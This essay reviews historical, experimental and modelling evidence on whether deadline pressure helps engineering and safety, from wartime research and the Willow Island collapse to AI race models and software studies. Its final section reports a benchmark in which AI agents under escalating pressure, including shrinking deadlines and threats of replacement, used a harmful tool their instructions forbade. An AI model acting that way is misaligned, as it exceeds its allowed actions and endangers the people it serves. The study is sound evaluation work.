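# Does deadline pressure produce safety and engineering progress? The historical evidence

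## The claim that deadlines produce progress, and how to test it

People are under deadline pressure when they have less time for a task than they would choose and face consequences for finishing late. Engineers, drug regulators, generals and programmers all work under it, and they disagree about how it affects their work. Supporters cite the atomic bomb, the Moon landing and the Covid-19 vaccines, while sceptics cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Boeing 737 MAX and drugs that were withdrawn after a hurried review.

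A writer in The New Atlantis observes that policymakers commonly call for "Manhattan projects" or "moonshots" against problems from cancer to climate change. In *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein found someone making such a call almost every week, for fusion power, cybersecurity and even nutritional supplements.

The question matters for artificial intelligence because developers are rapidly making their systems more capable, and AI safety research has to keep up. This research includes making systems behave as intended, testing whether they do, and limiting harm when they don't. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies asked the US government for help with pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for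 a way to pace AI*, 2026). If urgency reliably speeds up safety work too, there is less need for that help.

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has since gathered 1,386 signatures, including those of chief scientists at several leading companies. The signatories want the US to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, so that society has an "option to buy time", but they did not ask for the slowdown itself. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) likewise describes a request for the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary.

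### Two views of urgency

The best case for urgency comes from wartime research. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) examines the US Office of Scientific Research and Development, which began work in 1940 under the engineer Vannevar Bush and applied science to weapons and military medicine. Urgency focused the office's efforts. The office set research priorities with the people who would use the results, brought radar scientists and engineers together at MIT, and divided thousands of candidate malaria drugs among laboratories to avoid needless duplicate tests.

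Urgency also made the office more willing to spend. It put quick results ahead of low cost when choosing contractors, and it paid universities an extra 50% for overheads, and firms an extra 100%, so that they would lend their best people. When nobody knew which method of separating uranium isotopes would work at scale, the office paid for several instead of delaying, and kept going until one did. Gross and Sampat reason that in a crisis, spending too much on research is a much smaller mistake than spending too little.

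That argument is strong, but Gross and Sampat's own account shows two limits. The office drew on prewar basic science, and its leaders held that basic research should be done before a crisis. The office also had money, talent and direct access to the president in addition to urgency. A manager who only shortens a schedule reproduces the urgency without those other advantages, and urgency may not have been the part that mattered.

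The opposing claim is that when time runs short, people drop checks and upkeep first, because a skipped check does not show at once. The best source for this claim is Repenning and Sterman (2001), *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, which drew on more than a dozen case studies of ordinary firms in industries from semiconductors to oil. In their model, output depends on how many hours people work and how good the process is. A 20% longer week might yield 20% more output for as long as the overtime lasts. Removing the cause of a defect makes every later hour of work more productive, but the benefit takes months to arrive in a simple machine shop and can take several years in product development.

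Managers who are behind push for more hours. Once people can't work longer, they take time from maintenance, documentation and learning. Output rises straight away, because machines that would have stood idle for servicing keep running, and the damage appears only after what Repenning and Sterman call a "grace period". By then the worn machines and undocumented code have put everyone further behind, so the pressure grows and people cut upkeep again.

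Repenning and Sterman wrote about output and defects, so applying their model to safety extends it. The extension seems fair, and if anything the problem is worse for safety. A factory manager eventually notices neglected maintenance because yields fall, but skipping a safety check may have no visible effect until there is an accident, and usually there isn't one.

The two views conflict less than they appear to. Repenning and Sterman do not object to a manager who orders overtime to restart a broken production line and later makes up the lost maintenance. In most of the firms they studied, nobody made it up. The effect of deadline pressure may therefore depend largely on whether the pressure ever eases.

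### Kinds of pressure, kinds of result

People use "deadline" for situations that give those under pressure quite different reasons to act:

- A **delivery deadline** is a date by which a product, launch or decision is due, with safety as one constraint among several. Skipping a check helps to meet it.
- A **safety deadline** is a date by which someone must remove a hazard or make a protective measure work. A law that gives factory owners two years to fit guards to their machines sets one. Here the safety work is the thing due, although an owner in a hurry can still fit a bad guard.
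- A **race** is pressure that comes from a rival who may finish first, with no fixed date. Time saved in a race buys no rest, since the rival may be saving time as well.

A race also depends on what each side believes about the other, and those beliefs can be false. The Americans began work on the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one, but Wellerstein notes that Germany never committed the people and resources needed for a real production programme. *Are you really in a race?* gives another example, the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when the United States hurried to build long-range missiles because it wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead.

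AI developers are in a race, according to their own employees. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* say that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, even though all would prefer that everyone held back. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned AI at OpenAI and commented in a personal capacity, fears that competition between countries will make margins for error increasingly small.

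"Progress" needs the same care as "deadline" because it can mean speed (how soon the work is done), quality (how well the result does its job) or safety (whether making or using it harms anyone). An observer can measure speed on the day of delivery, but judging quality may take months of use, and judging safety may take years or require a rare combination of events. Anyone who assesses a hurried project early will therefore see the gain in speed before any loss in quality or safety.

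### A cooling tower at Willow Island

A collapse at Willow Island, West Virginia, is an example of concrete construction gaining speed and losing safety. In April 1978, a crew there was building a power station's cooling tower, a thin curved shell. On a normal day they poured a ring of concrete five feet (1.5 m) high, called a lift. The next morning they jacked up the scaffolding, moulds and hoisting gear. Only the tower supported the scaffold, and the newest lift bore most of the weight. On 27 April, as the crew started lift 29, lift 28 gave way and peeled off around the tower. All 51 workers on the scaffold died.

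The US National Bureau of Standards concluded in *Investigation of Construction Failure of Reinforced Concrete Cooling Tower at Willow Island* (1982) that the crew had most probably loaded the ring before its concrete was strong enough. Where the collapse began, the concrete was about 20 hours old and had a strength of roughly 220 pounds per square inch (psi). In *Analysis of Construction Conditions Affecting the Structural Response of the Cooling Tower*, Lew and Fattal (1980) calculated that under that morning's loads, the concrete would begin to crush if its strength was 1,000 psi or less. They found that a safety factor of two, which means the capacity to carry twice the expected load, required 4,000 psi.

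Margin is the gap between just enough and comfortably enough, meaning the strength, time or capacity beyond what the plan needs. Lew and Fattal warned against treating either number as a border between safe and unsafe, because the safety factor shrinks gradually as the concrete gets weaker. A crew can use up margin for weeks without noticing.

That seems to have happened here. *The Willow Island Collapse* (Halvorsen and Farahmandnia, 1985) compared the autumn lifts with those from the following spring. The weather was similar, but the crew worked faster in spring and so put weight on less mature concrete (maturity combines age and temperature). More than half of the spring lifts had rested on concrete about as immature as lift 28. They all held, which must have looked like evidence that the pace was fine. Halvorsen and Farahmandnia suspect that only a few days of rain kept the tower from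 failing sooner.

Pace was not the only factor in the collapse. Ten days earlier, the crew had moved the ground anchor of a cable that guided the concrete buckets, and Lew and Fattal found that lift 28 would probably have held if the anchor had stayed in place. (An extra row of bolts, whose absence was also suspected as a cause, would not have saved it.) However, Lew and Fattal calculated their 4,000 psi figure for the tower with the cable already moved, so concrete with a proper margin would have withstood the change. The builders had gained speed but clearly failed on safety. Quality is harder to judge, because the 27 lower lifts stayed up but samples of the supplier's cement fell short of the standard for their type.

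Hardening concrete is also a good example of serial work, which consists of steps that must wait for the result of an earlier step, so adding people can't shorten them. Concrete does harden faster in warm weather. Parallel work consists of steps or rival approaches that people can pursue at the same time, like the wartime methods for separating uranium. With enough money, a contractor could build ten towers at once, but each would still have to wait for its own concrete to harden.

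This is why a crash programme, a project that uses far more money and people than usual to finish sooner, can greatly speed up one task but barely speed up another. Money speeds up parallel work. When the remaining work is serial and nobody can find a quicker way to do each step, the only way to go faster is to begin the next step before the previous one is ready, which uses up margin.

After the accident, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, required builders to test concrete before removing the moulds, according to Insurance Journal's *45 Years Ago, the Deadliest Construction Accident in U.S. Killed 51* (2023). Under OSHA's *Requirements for cast-in-place concrete*, an employer must now establish that the concrete can support its own weight and any load on it, either by meeting conditions in the building plans or by a standard strength test. This check takes time on every pour and the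 concrete will usually pass, so a manager who is running late will want to skip it.

### Why famous cases settle so little

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a method by its successes and forgetting its failures. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, illustrate it with an imaginary population of successes and failures. A writer picks five successes, four of which share some feature, but only six of all 17 successes have it. When the failures are counted too, the feature is associated more with failure than with success. Working to an urgent deadline could be such a feature.

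Readers do not correct for one-sided examples, even when warned. Lifchits and colleagues showed people five billion-dollar companies, each founded by both college graduates and dropouts. One group saw only the founders who had graduated, and another saw only those who had dropped out. Participants then bet, for a bonus, on which kind of founder was more likely to produce the next billion-dollar company. Those who had seen the dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout, although everyone had acknowledged that the examples were one-sided.

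People remember great projects in much the same way. Wellerstein argues that people invoke the American "War on Cancer" much less often than the atomic bomb because cancer still kills a great many people, so the programme looks like a failure even though doctors can now treat many cancers. Gross and Sampat, who make the best case for crisis research, list as an open question whether there are failed crisis programmes to learn from. Nobody can work out a success rate without the failures. The bomb project also had secrecy, industrial contractors and a budget that grew fivefold, so a speaker who credits its urgency has picked one feature out of several.

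Accident stories have the opposite fault. Investigators start from a disaster and find a schedule that was too tight, but they seldom count the times when an equally tight schedule caused no harm. Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge the pace of work. If the Willow Island crew had stopped at lift 27, people would have called the same pace efficient. Halvorsen and Farahmandnia's comparison of lifts is valuable because it includes the ones that held.

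Case histories and accident investigations are still the best way to learn how pressure changed a particular decision, but they cannot show how often pressure changes decisions. Production records help with that because they list every ship or spacecraft, good and bad, though fast producers may differ from slow ones in other ways. A natural experiment, in which a rule or accident puts pressure on some cases but not on similar ones, comes closer to isolating the cause because researchers can compare the two groups.

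In a true experiment, researchers randomly assign some participants less time, which establishes cause and effect for that task. But the tasks are usually small and last hours or days, and researchers can't wait for a one-in-a-thousand disaster, so experiments tend to provide better evidence about speed than about safety. Researchers can use models to study unprecedented situations, such as a race to build very powerful AI, by working out what follows from stated assumptions. The results depend on those assumptions, so a model that assumes speed and safety compete for the same hours will show a trade-off between them.

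## What models of research and racing predict

In the 1950s and 1960s, American economists studying weapons programmes worked out what it should cost to get a missile or a fighter aircraft sooner. In their models, spending more shortens development, up to a point. Later models of races replace the single buyer with two or more rivals, each of whom can gain time by being less careful.

### Why each month saved costs more than the last

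Merton Peck and F. M. Scherer proposed in 1962 that a developer can trade money for time, an idea they had first heard at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Scherer (2011) recalls in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* that they listed three ways to finish sooner, all of them wasteful. Managers can add people, but each new person contributes less than the one before. They can start a step early, before the previous one has yielded all its information, and risk having to redo it. Or they can pay for several approaches at once, knowing that some will prove unnecessary.

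Scherer (1966) showed in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* why the price climbs faster and faster. Suppose a team can think of ten ways to solve a problem, each with a 20% chance of working, and each takes one period to try. Trying all ten gives an 89% chance that at least one works. A team that tries them one at a time can stop at the first success, so on average it pays for fewer than five. A team that runs all ten together pays for all ten. His formulas give these averages:

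| Approaches run at once | Periods until success or giving up | Approaches paid for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Trying two approaches at a time instead of one saves two periods and adds half an approach to the total, while going from five to ten saves only a third of a period and adds more than three approaches.

The cost can still be worth paying. Scherer found that a team should run more approaches at once when the finished result is worth more in each period of use. Gross and Sampat make a similar case for lavish spending in a crisis.

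Researchers can't easily check whether real projects follow such a curve, because nobody runs the same project twice at different speeds. *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1971) used managers' estimates for 29 product innovations to work out how long each project should have taken to earn the most profit, and compared that with how long it actually took. These estimates are probably better than nothing, but they include managers' guesses about schedules that never happened.

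General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted to Scherer and others in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer's explanation was that a slow project keeps paying for overheads such as buildings and permanent staff, so finishing sooner saves money until the schedule becomes very tight.

The general may have been right about many ordinary projects. In *Time compression (dis)economies*, Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018) estimated the relation between time and cost for 459 oil and gas investments. About 88% could have been both faster and cheaper, and finishing a month sooner would have saved $6.3 million on average. The other 12% had reached the point where going faster cost more. Research involves more guesswork, so the share may well be different in a laboratory.

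A deadline could therefore do some good just by removing slack. But slack and safety margin look alike on a schedule. At Willow Island, nobody seemed to be working on the concrete while it hardened, so a manager judging by cost alone would have counted a shorter wait as a saving.

### Parallel approaches when nobody knows what will work

If each approach fails with probability q, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of N approaches works is 1 − q^N. If each has a 30% chance of working, three approaches all fail 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so at least one works 66% of the time. With six approaches, that rises to 88%. The second three cost as much as the first three and add only 22 percentage points, but they may be worth the money for a project that must not fail.

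Richard Nelson developed this reasoning at the RAND Corporation, which studied research policy for the US Air Force. Nelson (1959) concluded in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* that parallel work suits projects that seek a large technical advance, where nobody knows which design is best and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

In Nelson's 1961 example, which Scherer reproduces, the air force is developing a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Test flights then show whether the design is good or poor. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. With one prototype, the air force can expect to spend $90 million and wait 58 months. With two, it can expect to spend $88 million and wait about 51 months, because it is less likely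 to be left with only a poor design to develop. A third prototype cuts the expected wait to about 46 months and raises the expected bill to $91 million. If each month of delay costs the air force $1 million, three prototypes are the best choice.

Scherer pointed out that Nelson compared only plans that build all the prototypes at the same time. An air force could instead build one, test it, and start another only if the first disappoints. With up to three prototypes built this way, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, but the wait grows to almost 66 months. Parallel work therefore saves time but costs more, as it does in Scherer's own model. The second prototype looks free only because Nelson left out the option of building them one at a time.

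The wartime effort to make bomb material shows why even a patient planner might want several approaches. Officials initially backed five methods, and in May 1942 they expected each to cost about $100 million. Opinions on which was most promising changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was among the favourites in December 1941, but it proved intractable, and officials cancelled its production plant less than a year later.

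The benefit of trying several approaches depends most on how independent they are. Scherer warned that when a single organisation runs them all, they tend to follow the narrow line its senior people favour, and he cited the Air Force's early attachment to one method of protecting missiles as they re-entered the atmosphere. Suppose six approaches all rest on one premise that has a 50% chance of being true. If the premise is true, each has a 60% chance of working; if it is false, none does. Each approach then has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is just under 50%, compared with 88% if they were independent. Adding a hundred more approaches that rest on the same premise would not raise it above 50%. Six ways of monitoring an AI system would have this weakness if they all relied on the system writing out its reasoning honestly.

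The calculation also assumes that people can recognise a success. Test flights expose a bad fighter plane fairly quickly, but a safeguard against a rare accident can pass every test and still not work. The team that built it will then stop looking for a better one.

### What extra people cannot speed up

Call the serial share of a project s, and suppose that n times as many people split the rest evenly between them. The serial part takes as long as it did before and the rest takes (1 − s)/n of the original time, so

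speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Amdahl (1967), whose paper *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* was about computers with many processors. For example, with ten times the staff, a project that is 10% serial goes 5.3 times as fast, while one that is 40% serial goes 2.2 times as fast. With a hundred times the staff, the speed-ups are 9.2 and 2.5. However many people are added, the speed-up can't exceed 1/s, where s is the serial fraction, so the limits for these two projects are 10 and 2.5.

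The formula holds the amount of work fixed. An organisation with ten times the staff might prefer to do more in the same time, for example by testing a product under ten times as many conditions. It would then know more about the product, and for safety that could be a better use of the money than finishing sooner.

In another way the formula is too optimistic, because it leaves out the time it takes to absorb new people. Frederick Brooks, who managed IBM's Operating System/360 during its design, described the problem in *The Mythical Man-Month*. If every part of a task needs separate coordination with every other part, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 links to maintain. Five people have 10 links, ten have 45 and fifty have 1,225. Past some size, each newcomer takes up more of their colleagues' time than they contribute.

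Brooks's law follows from this: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks admitted that this was an outrageous oversimplification. Managers can reduce the number of links by splitting the work cleanly. Ten people in two teams of five, with one link between the teams, have 21 links instead of 45. But a clean split takes planning, which people do best at the start of a project, so a manager who adds staff because a delivery deadline is close adds them at the worst time.

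### Races in which caution costs the lead

The models so far cover a person in a hurry who chooses how much to spend, but in a race the pace also depends on what rivals choose. Economists have modelled races for patents since at least the 1970s, and Hill and Stein have modelled scientists who rush to publish before their rivals. In a race to build powerful AI, the winner's mistake could also harm everyone, including the losers.

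The best-known model of this kind comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first such AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster.

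A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' "enmity". At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that winning depends mainly on skill, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

Suppose nobody knows how capable anyone is. A team that trims its safety level a little gains a better chance of winning, which is worth more to it when e is high and μ is low. It also runs a greater risk of disaster in the one case in n in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

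safety level = μ / (e × n)

or at total safety if that comes to more than 1. A larger n lowers the level because a team that will probably lose has less to fear from its own carelessness. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
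| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity to 0.5 cuts the 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour merging teams and building trust between them.

"Racing to the Precipice" finds, surprisingly, that the risk is higher when teams know one another's capabilities. The leader's safety level then depends on its lead over the runner-up, so a close race is dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones skimp on safety. More rivals usually mean more risk, but in this case a larger field can lower it if skill matters enough, because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win. With e = 0.5 (the enmity between teams) and μ = 5 (the importance of skill), going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

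It is doubtful that secrecy helps. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that it can hinder trust, and the teams in their model choose a safety level only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed continuously, so each can respond to the other. This seems more realistic for AI companies, which release new systems repeatedly. According to a summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to keep to a slower pace, understandably, since a firm would hesitate to hold back if it couldn't tell whether its rival was doing the same.

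### The Chicago model

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms with limited resources, so whatever a firm spends on speed it can't spend on safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. According to the University of Chicago's policy school, the model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first to AGI and that an unsafe AGI might cause a catastrophe, which the economists call "doom" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

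In the model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms leads each to put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative for them. Dziuda argues that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) independently reaches a similar result, that a firm gains no protection by waiting if ruin is equally likely whoever reaches AGI first.

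Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also makes a catastrophe on arrival more likely, as is commonly concluded, when there are more than the critical number of firms. With fewer firms, it makes a catastrophe less likely, because firms that expect to gain from AGI spend enough of the extra resources on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make a catastrophe on arrival more likely in a market with two or three developers.

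If one firm convincingly commits to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. The economists see similar promise in a government project that puts safety ahead of speed. Both ideas depend on rivals believing the commitment, which is the difficulty *Pacing the Frontier* describes.

### How the models treat safety research

The Chicago model and *Racing to the Precipice* describe how much caution a developer chooses. They mostly leave out how fast researchers can discover what caution requires, which determines whether safety work can keep up. *Racing to the Precipice* includes no safety research. A team in its model can have total safety immediately if it accepts a lower score.

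Fudenberg and Koh do include progress in safety. They model it as a threshold of capability below which AI is not dangerous, and the threshold rises at a steady rate they fix in advance. Two evenly matched firms pause when they are slightly above the threshold and race when they are far above it, presumably because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long to be worthwhile. Under one simple assumption about how danger grows with the distance above the threshold, racing remains an outcome even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Faster safety research would therefore help, but it would not remove the incentive to race.

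*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) goes further and gives safety research its own productivity. In its full-speed scenario, an 18-month burst of AI progress ends in catastrophe 75% of the time, and both the length and the percentage are inputs. The productivity of safety research is also set in advance, at the value that reproduces a 40% outcome in another scenario, where developers must make safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). This is a reasonable way to compare policies on a common footing, but it provides no evidence about how productive safety research is, because the model assumes that productivity from the start.

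The missing number, the share of research that is serial (must be done in sequence), matters because money affects both capabilities and safety. Suppose a boom gives both fields ten times the staff, and that capabilities work is 10% serial while safety work is 40% serial. Capabilities research then goes 5.3 times as fast and safety research 2.2 times as fast, so safety falls behind even though its staff grew just as much. If the shares were reversed, safety would pull ahead. AI researchers disagree about how serial alignment research is (the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend), and a formula can't resolve that disagreement.

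These equations also have no term for the greater concentration that people usually have in mind when they praise deadlines, or for the mistakes that tired engineers make.

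## Experiments and workplace studies of time pressure

People who have to answer sooner usually answer less accurately, partly because evidence takes time to collect. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) mentions that biologists have seen this speed-accuracy trade-off even in ants and bumblebees.

Tiokhin and Derex (2019), in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, built an experiment around that delay. Students at Arizona State University saw a grid of 25 black tiles, each hiding yellow or blue, and had to guess which colour was more common. They could turn over one tile a second. They earned 15 cents for a correct guess and lost 15 cents for a wrong one, then saw a new grid. If 15 of the tiles are blue, a player who turns over tiles at random and guesses the colour that has appeared more often will be right 60%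 of the time after one tile, 70% after five and 78% after nine.

Some students played alone for 20 minutes. Others raced against the recorded play of an earlier participant, and scored nothing on any grid that participant had already guessed correctly. The racers turned over fewer tiles before guessing and were right less often.

Competition might make up for lost care if it made people work harder. To test whether it does, Tiokhin and Derex had other players solve an arithmetic problem before each click, so those who calculated faster could gather more evidence in the same time. In a pilot with 47 players, racers solved more problems per minute. In the main experiment, with 260 players, they found no evidence of extra effort, but the results were too imprecise to rule it out.

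The racers weren't necessarily panicking. Tiokhin and Derex calculated that the most profitable plan against a patient rival is to guess at the same moment as the rival or sooner. *Rivals in the dark* describes an earlier experiment in which competition also drastically reduced how much people looked before choosing, and its simulations showed that a quick look is advantageous when rivals are likely to choose quickly. The teams in the AI race models cut safety for much the same reason. But a wrong guess about tiles hurts only the player, so the game can't show how much more careful people would be if their mistakes could hurt others.

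### Faster but less thorough software work

Researchers have studied time pressure in software more than in most kinds of engineering. Kuutila and colleagues went through 5,414 sources and kept 102 papers. Most of the high-quality studies found that time pressure raised productivity and lowered quality. Four experiments with students show the pattern and its exceptions:

| Task | Results per hour | Quality under time pressure |
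|---|---|---|
| Testing a program by hand | Higher | Each tester found fewer defects |
| Reviewing a list of requirements | Higher | Slightly fewer defects found, possibly by chance |
| Writing test cases | Higher | No difference |
| Writing database queries | No clear change | Fewer correct answers on the simple queries |

The hurried testers found defects faster but stopped sooner, so each missed more. The researchers calculated that a group of hurried testers could find about as many defects as unhurried ones with 59% less effort, or 71% more with the same effort, though someone would have to remove the duplicates. Time pressure could therefore improve testing if managers used the saved hours to add testers, but cutting hours alone makes testing less thorough.

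The students writing database queries could not find a way to speed up. Less time simply left them with fewer correct answers.

Company records mostly agree with the experiments. Across more than 200 projects at one global organisation, the expected number of defects was 47% higher at the greatest time pressure than at the least. Pressure was measured indirectly, by how unevenly teams finished their tasks from month to month. At a telecom company, a study traced 40% of defects to time pressure. The share was 70% for faulty algorithms but 17% for missing or wrong functions.

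People also seem to check their work less under pressure, as Repenning and Sterman's model predicts. In a survey of 226 people from companies of many sizes, three-quarters named time pressure as an obstacle to reviewing software, more than named any other obstacle.

Some evidence favours deadlines. Kuutila and colleagues describe one experiment in which people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news, and another in which they were less inclined to continue a failing project. Both behaviours would help safety, although people surely find it easier to report bad news in an experiment than to their own boss.

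Most of the models that managers use to estimate costs assume that a compressed schedule increases the total work, but most of the studies that measured the effect found that it reduced the work or the time taken. Kuutila and colleagues suggest that both can be right over different periods, because a hurried team finishes sooner but leaves some errors to be fixed later during maintenance.

### Is there a best amount of pressure?

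Many managers believe that a little pressure helps but a lot hurts. The idea goes back to the Yerkes-Dodson law, which psychologists proposed in the early 20th century. It holds that arousal (alertness and tension) improves performance up to a point and then worsens it, so a graph of the relationship looks like an upside-down U.

The evidence for such a curve in software is mixed. *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development* (Nan, Harter and Thomas, 2003) found that projects took the least time and effort under moderate schedule pressure, with no significant effect on quality. *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time* (Nan and Harter, 2009) used better-documented data from a large technology firm. It found the curve for budget pressure but, contrary to the researchers' prediction, not for schedule pressure. Nan and Harter suspected that clients'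 involvement had eroded the benefits of a tight schedule.

That result is easy to misunderstand. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2017) reported that Nan and Harter had found the curve for both kinds of pressure. The same review describes an experiment on auditors that found no such curve. The auditors' performance fell as pressure rose, and fell further on the more complex of two tasks. The experimenters thought the tasks might not have been dull enough to show the harm of too little pressure.

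The inverted U is also hard to disprove, because a believer can say that pressure was below the peak when a deadline helped and above it when a deadline hurt. The curve is of little use to a manager who can't locate the peak in advance.

The effect of pressure may depend on how managers handle it. In a survey of software teams, teamwork was best under moderate pressure and worse under heavy pressure. The harm disappeared in teams whose managers paced the work by setting interim milestones, coordinating tasks and changing priorities. Survey answers are weaker evidence than measured output, but these suggest that part of the damage comes from disorganisation, which a good manager can reduce.

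Researchers followed an internet start-up for 19 months as it grew from four students into a $125 million company and then went bankrupt. Its managers deliberately created a sense of emergency to speed up decisions. This helped the company grow at first, but growth seemed to require still faster decisions. The urgency became permanent, and eventually the managers ignored valid objections because deciding quickly had become more important than deciding well. Many start-ups fail for other reasons, so the rushed decisions may not have caused the bankruptcy.

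### Spaced deadlines and a failed replication

A deadline might help by making it harder to put work off, even if it doesn't shorten the work. In the best-known study of this, *Procrastination, deadlines, and performance* (2002), Ariely and Wertenbroch reported that people willingly set themselves deadlines with penalties for missing them, and that some deadlines set by others improved performance even more. Their second study compared evenly spaced deadlines for several tasks with a single deadline at the end.

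Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated that study and found that changing the deadlines, including spacing them evenly, had a negligible effect on all three measures of performance. According to Data Colada, a blog that scrutinises behavioural research, Ariely and Wertenbroch then asked the journal to retract their article. Ariely (2026), in *An Update*, acknowledged "serious anomalies" in the data and wrote that the surviving records were insufficient to explain them.

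The failure also affects a review of 102 papers by Kuutila and colleagues, who cite the 2002 article as evidence that intermediate deadlines improve quality. They use it to argue that agile development, which splits a project into short rounds, copes well with time pressure. They have other reasons for that view, but the 2002 article no longer supports it.

The replication removes the strongest experimental reason to think that dividing a long project into frequent deadlines makes the result better. It compared spaced deadlines with a final one, not with no deadline at all, so it doesn't show that deadlines are useless.

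Some evidence suggests that planned breaks from deadlines help. A large software company set aside buffer periods after every few weeks of development, when coding stopped and teams could review their work or deal with surprises. Teams with buffers kept to their schedules better and met their release dates. This fits the idea that pressure does less harm when it regularly eases, though a company that plans buffers may also be better managed in other ways.

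### An order to double output with AI

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within twelve months by using AI. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer (proposed code changes, which colleagues normally review before they are merged). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3.

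The order itself seems to have had little direct effect, since output barely changed when it arrived. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI, and grew to roughly 1.5 times its earlier level as developers used AI more. The rest of the doubling reached everyone at about the same time in early 2026, so He and colleagues could not tell what caused it. They also could not isolate any effect of the target, because it applied to the whole company from the same day. The order may still have raised output indirectly by persuading people to adopt AI.

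The median pull request nearly doubled in size, so developers did not reach the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. But a low revert rate is weak evidence of good quality, because developers revert a change only if they notice a fault and decide to undo the whole change. Often they patch the fault instead. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that is merely hard to maintain may never be reverted. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems.

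Meanwhile, people were checking less of the code. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. If the AI reviewers are good, the company may have lost little. If they miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code, the revert rate could stay low because fewer people are in a position to notice those faults. A better test would count security flaws and service failures over several years and have experts inspect a random sample of the merged code.

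### AI agents under a deadline

AI systems increasingly do such work as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pressure makes agents break safety rules. Its 979 scenarios covered cybersecurity, biological and chemical hazards, and AI systems that copy themselves or gain resources. In each one, the agent had a safe tool for its task and a harmful tool that its instructions clearly warned against. The tools were simulated.

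The safe tool always returned an error. The agent had up to 12 turns to respond, and then messages began to arrive urging it to finish. There were up to 12 messages, each more intense than the last, and the later ones came from more senior people. In the time-pressure version, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour. Other versions used money, scarce resources, threats to replace the agent, offers of power, or hints that nobody was watching. Sehwag and colleagues counted the share of scenarios in which the agent used the harmful tool at any point. Five of the 12 models show how widely the results varied:

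| Model | Before any pressure | Average of six kinds of pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 15.9% |
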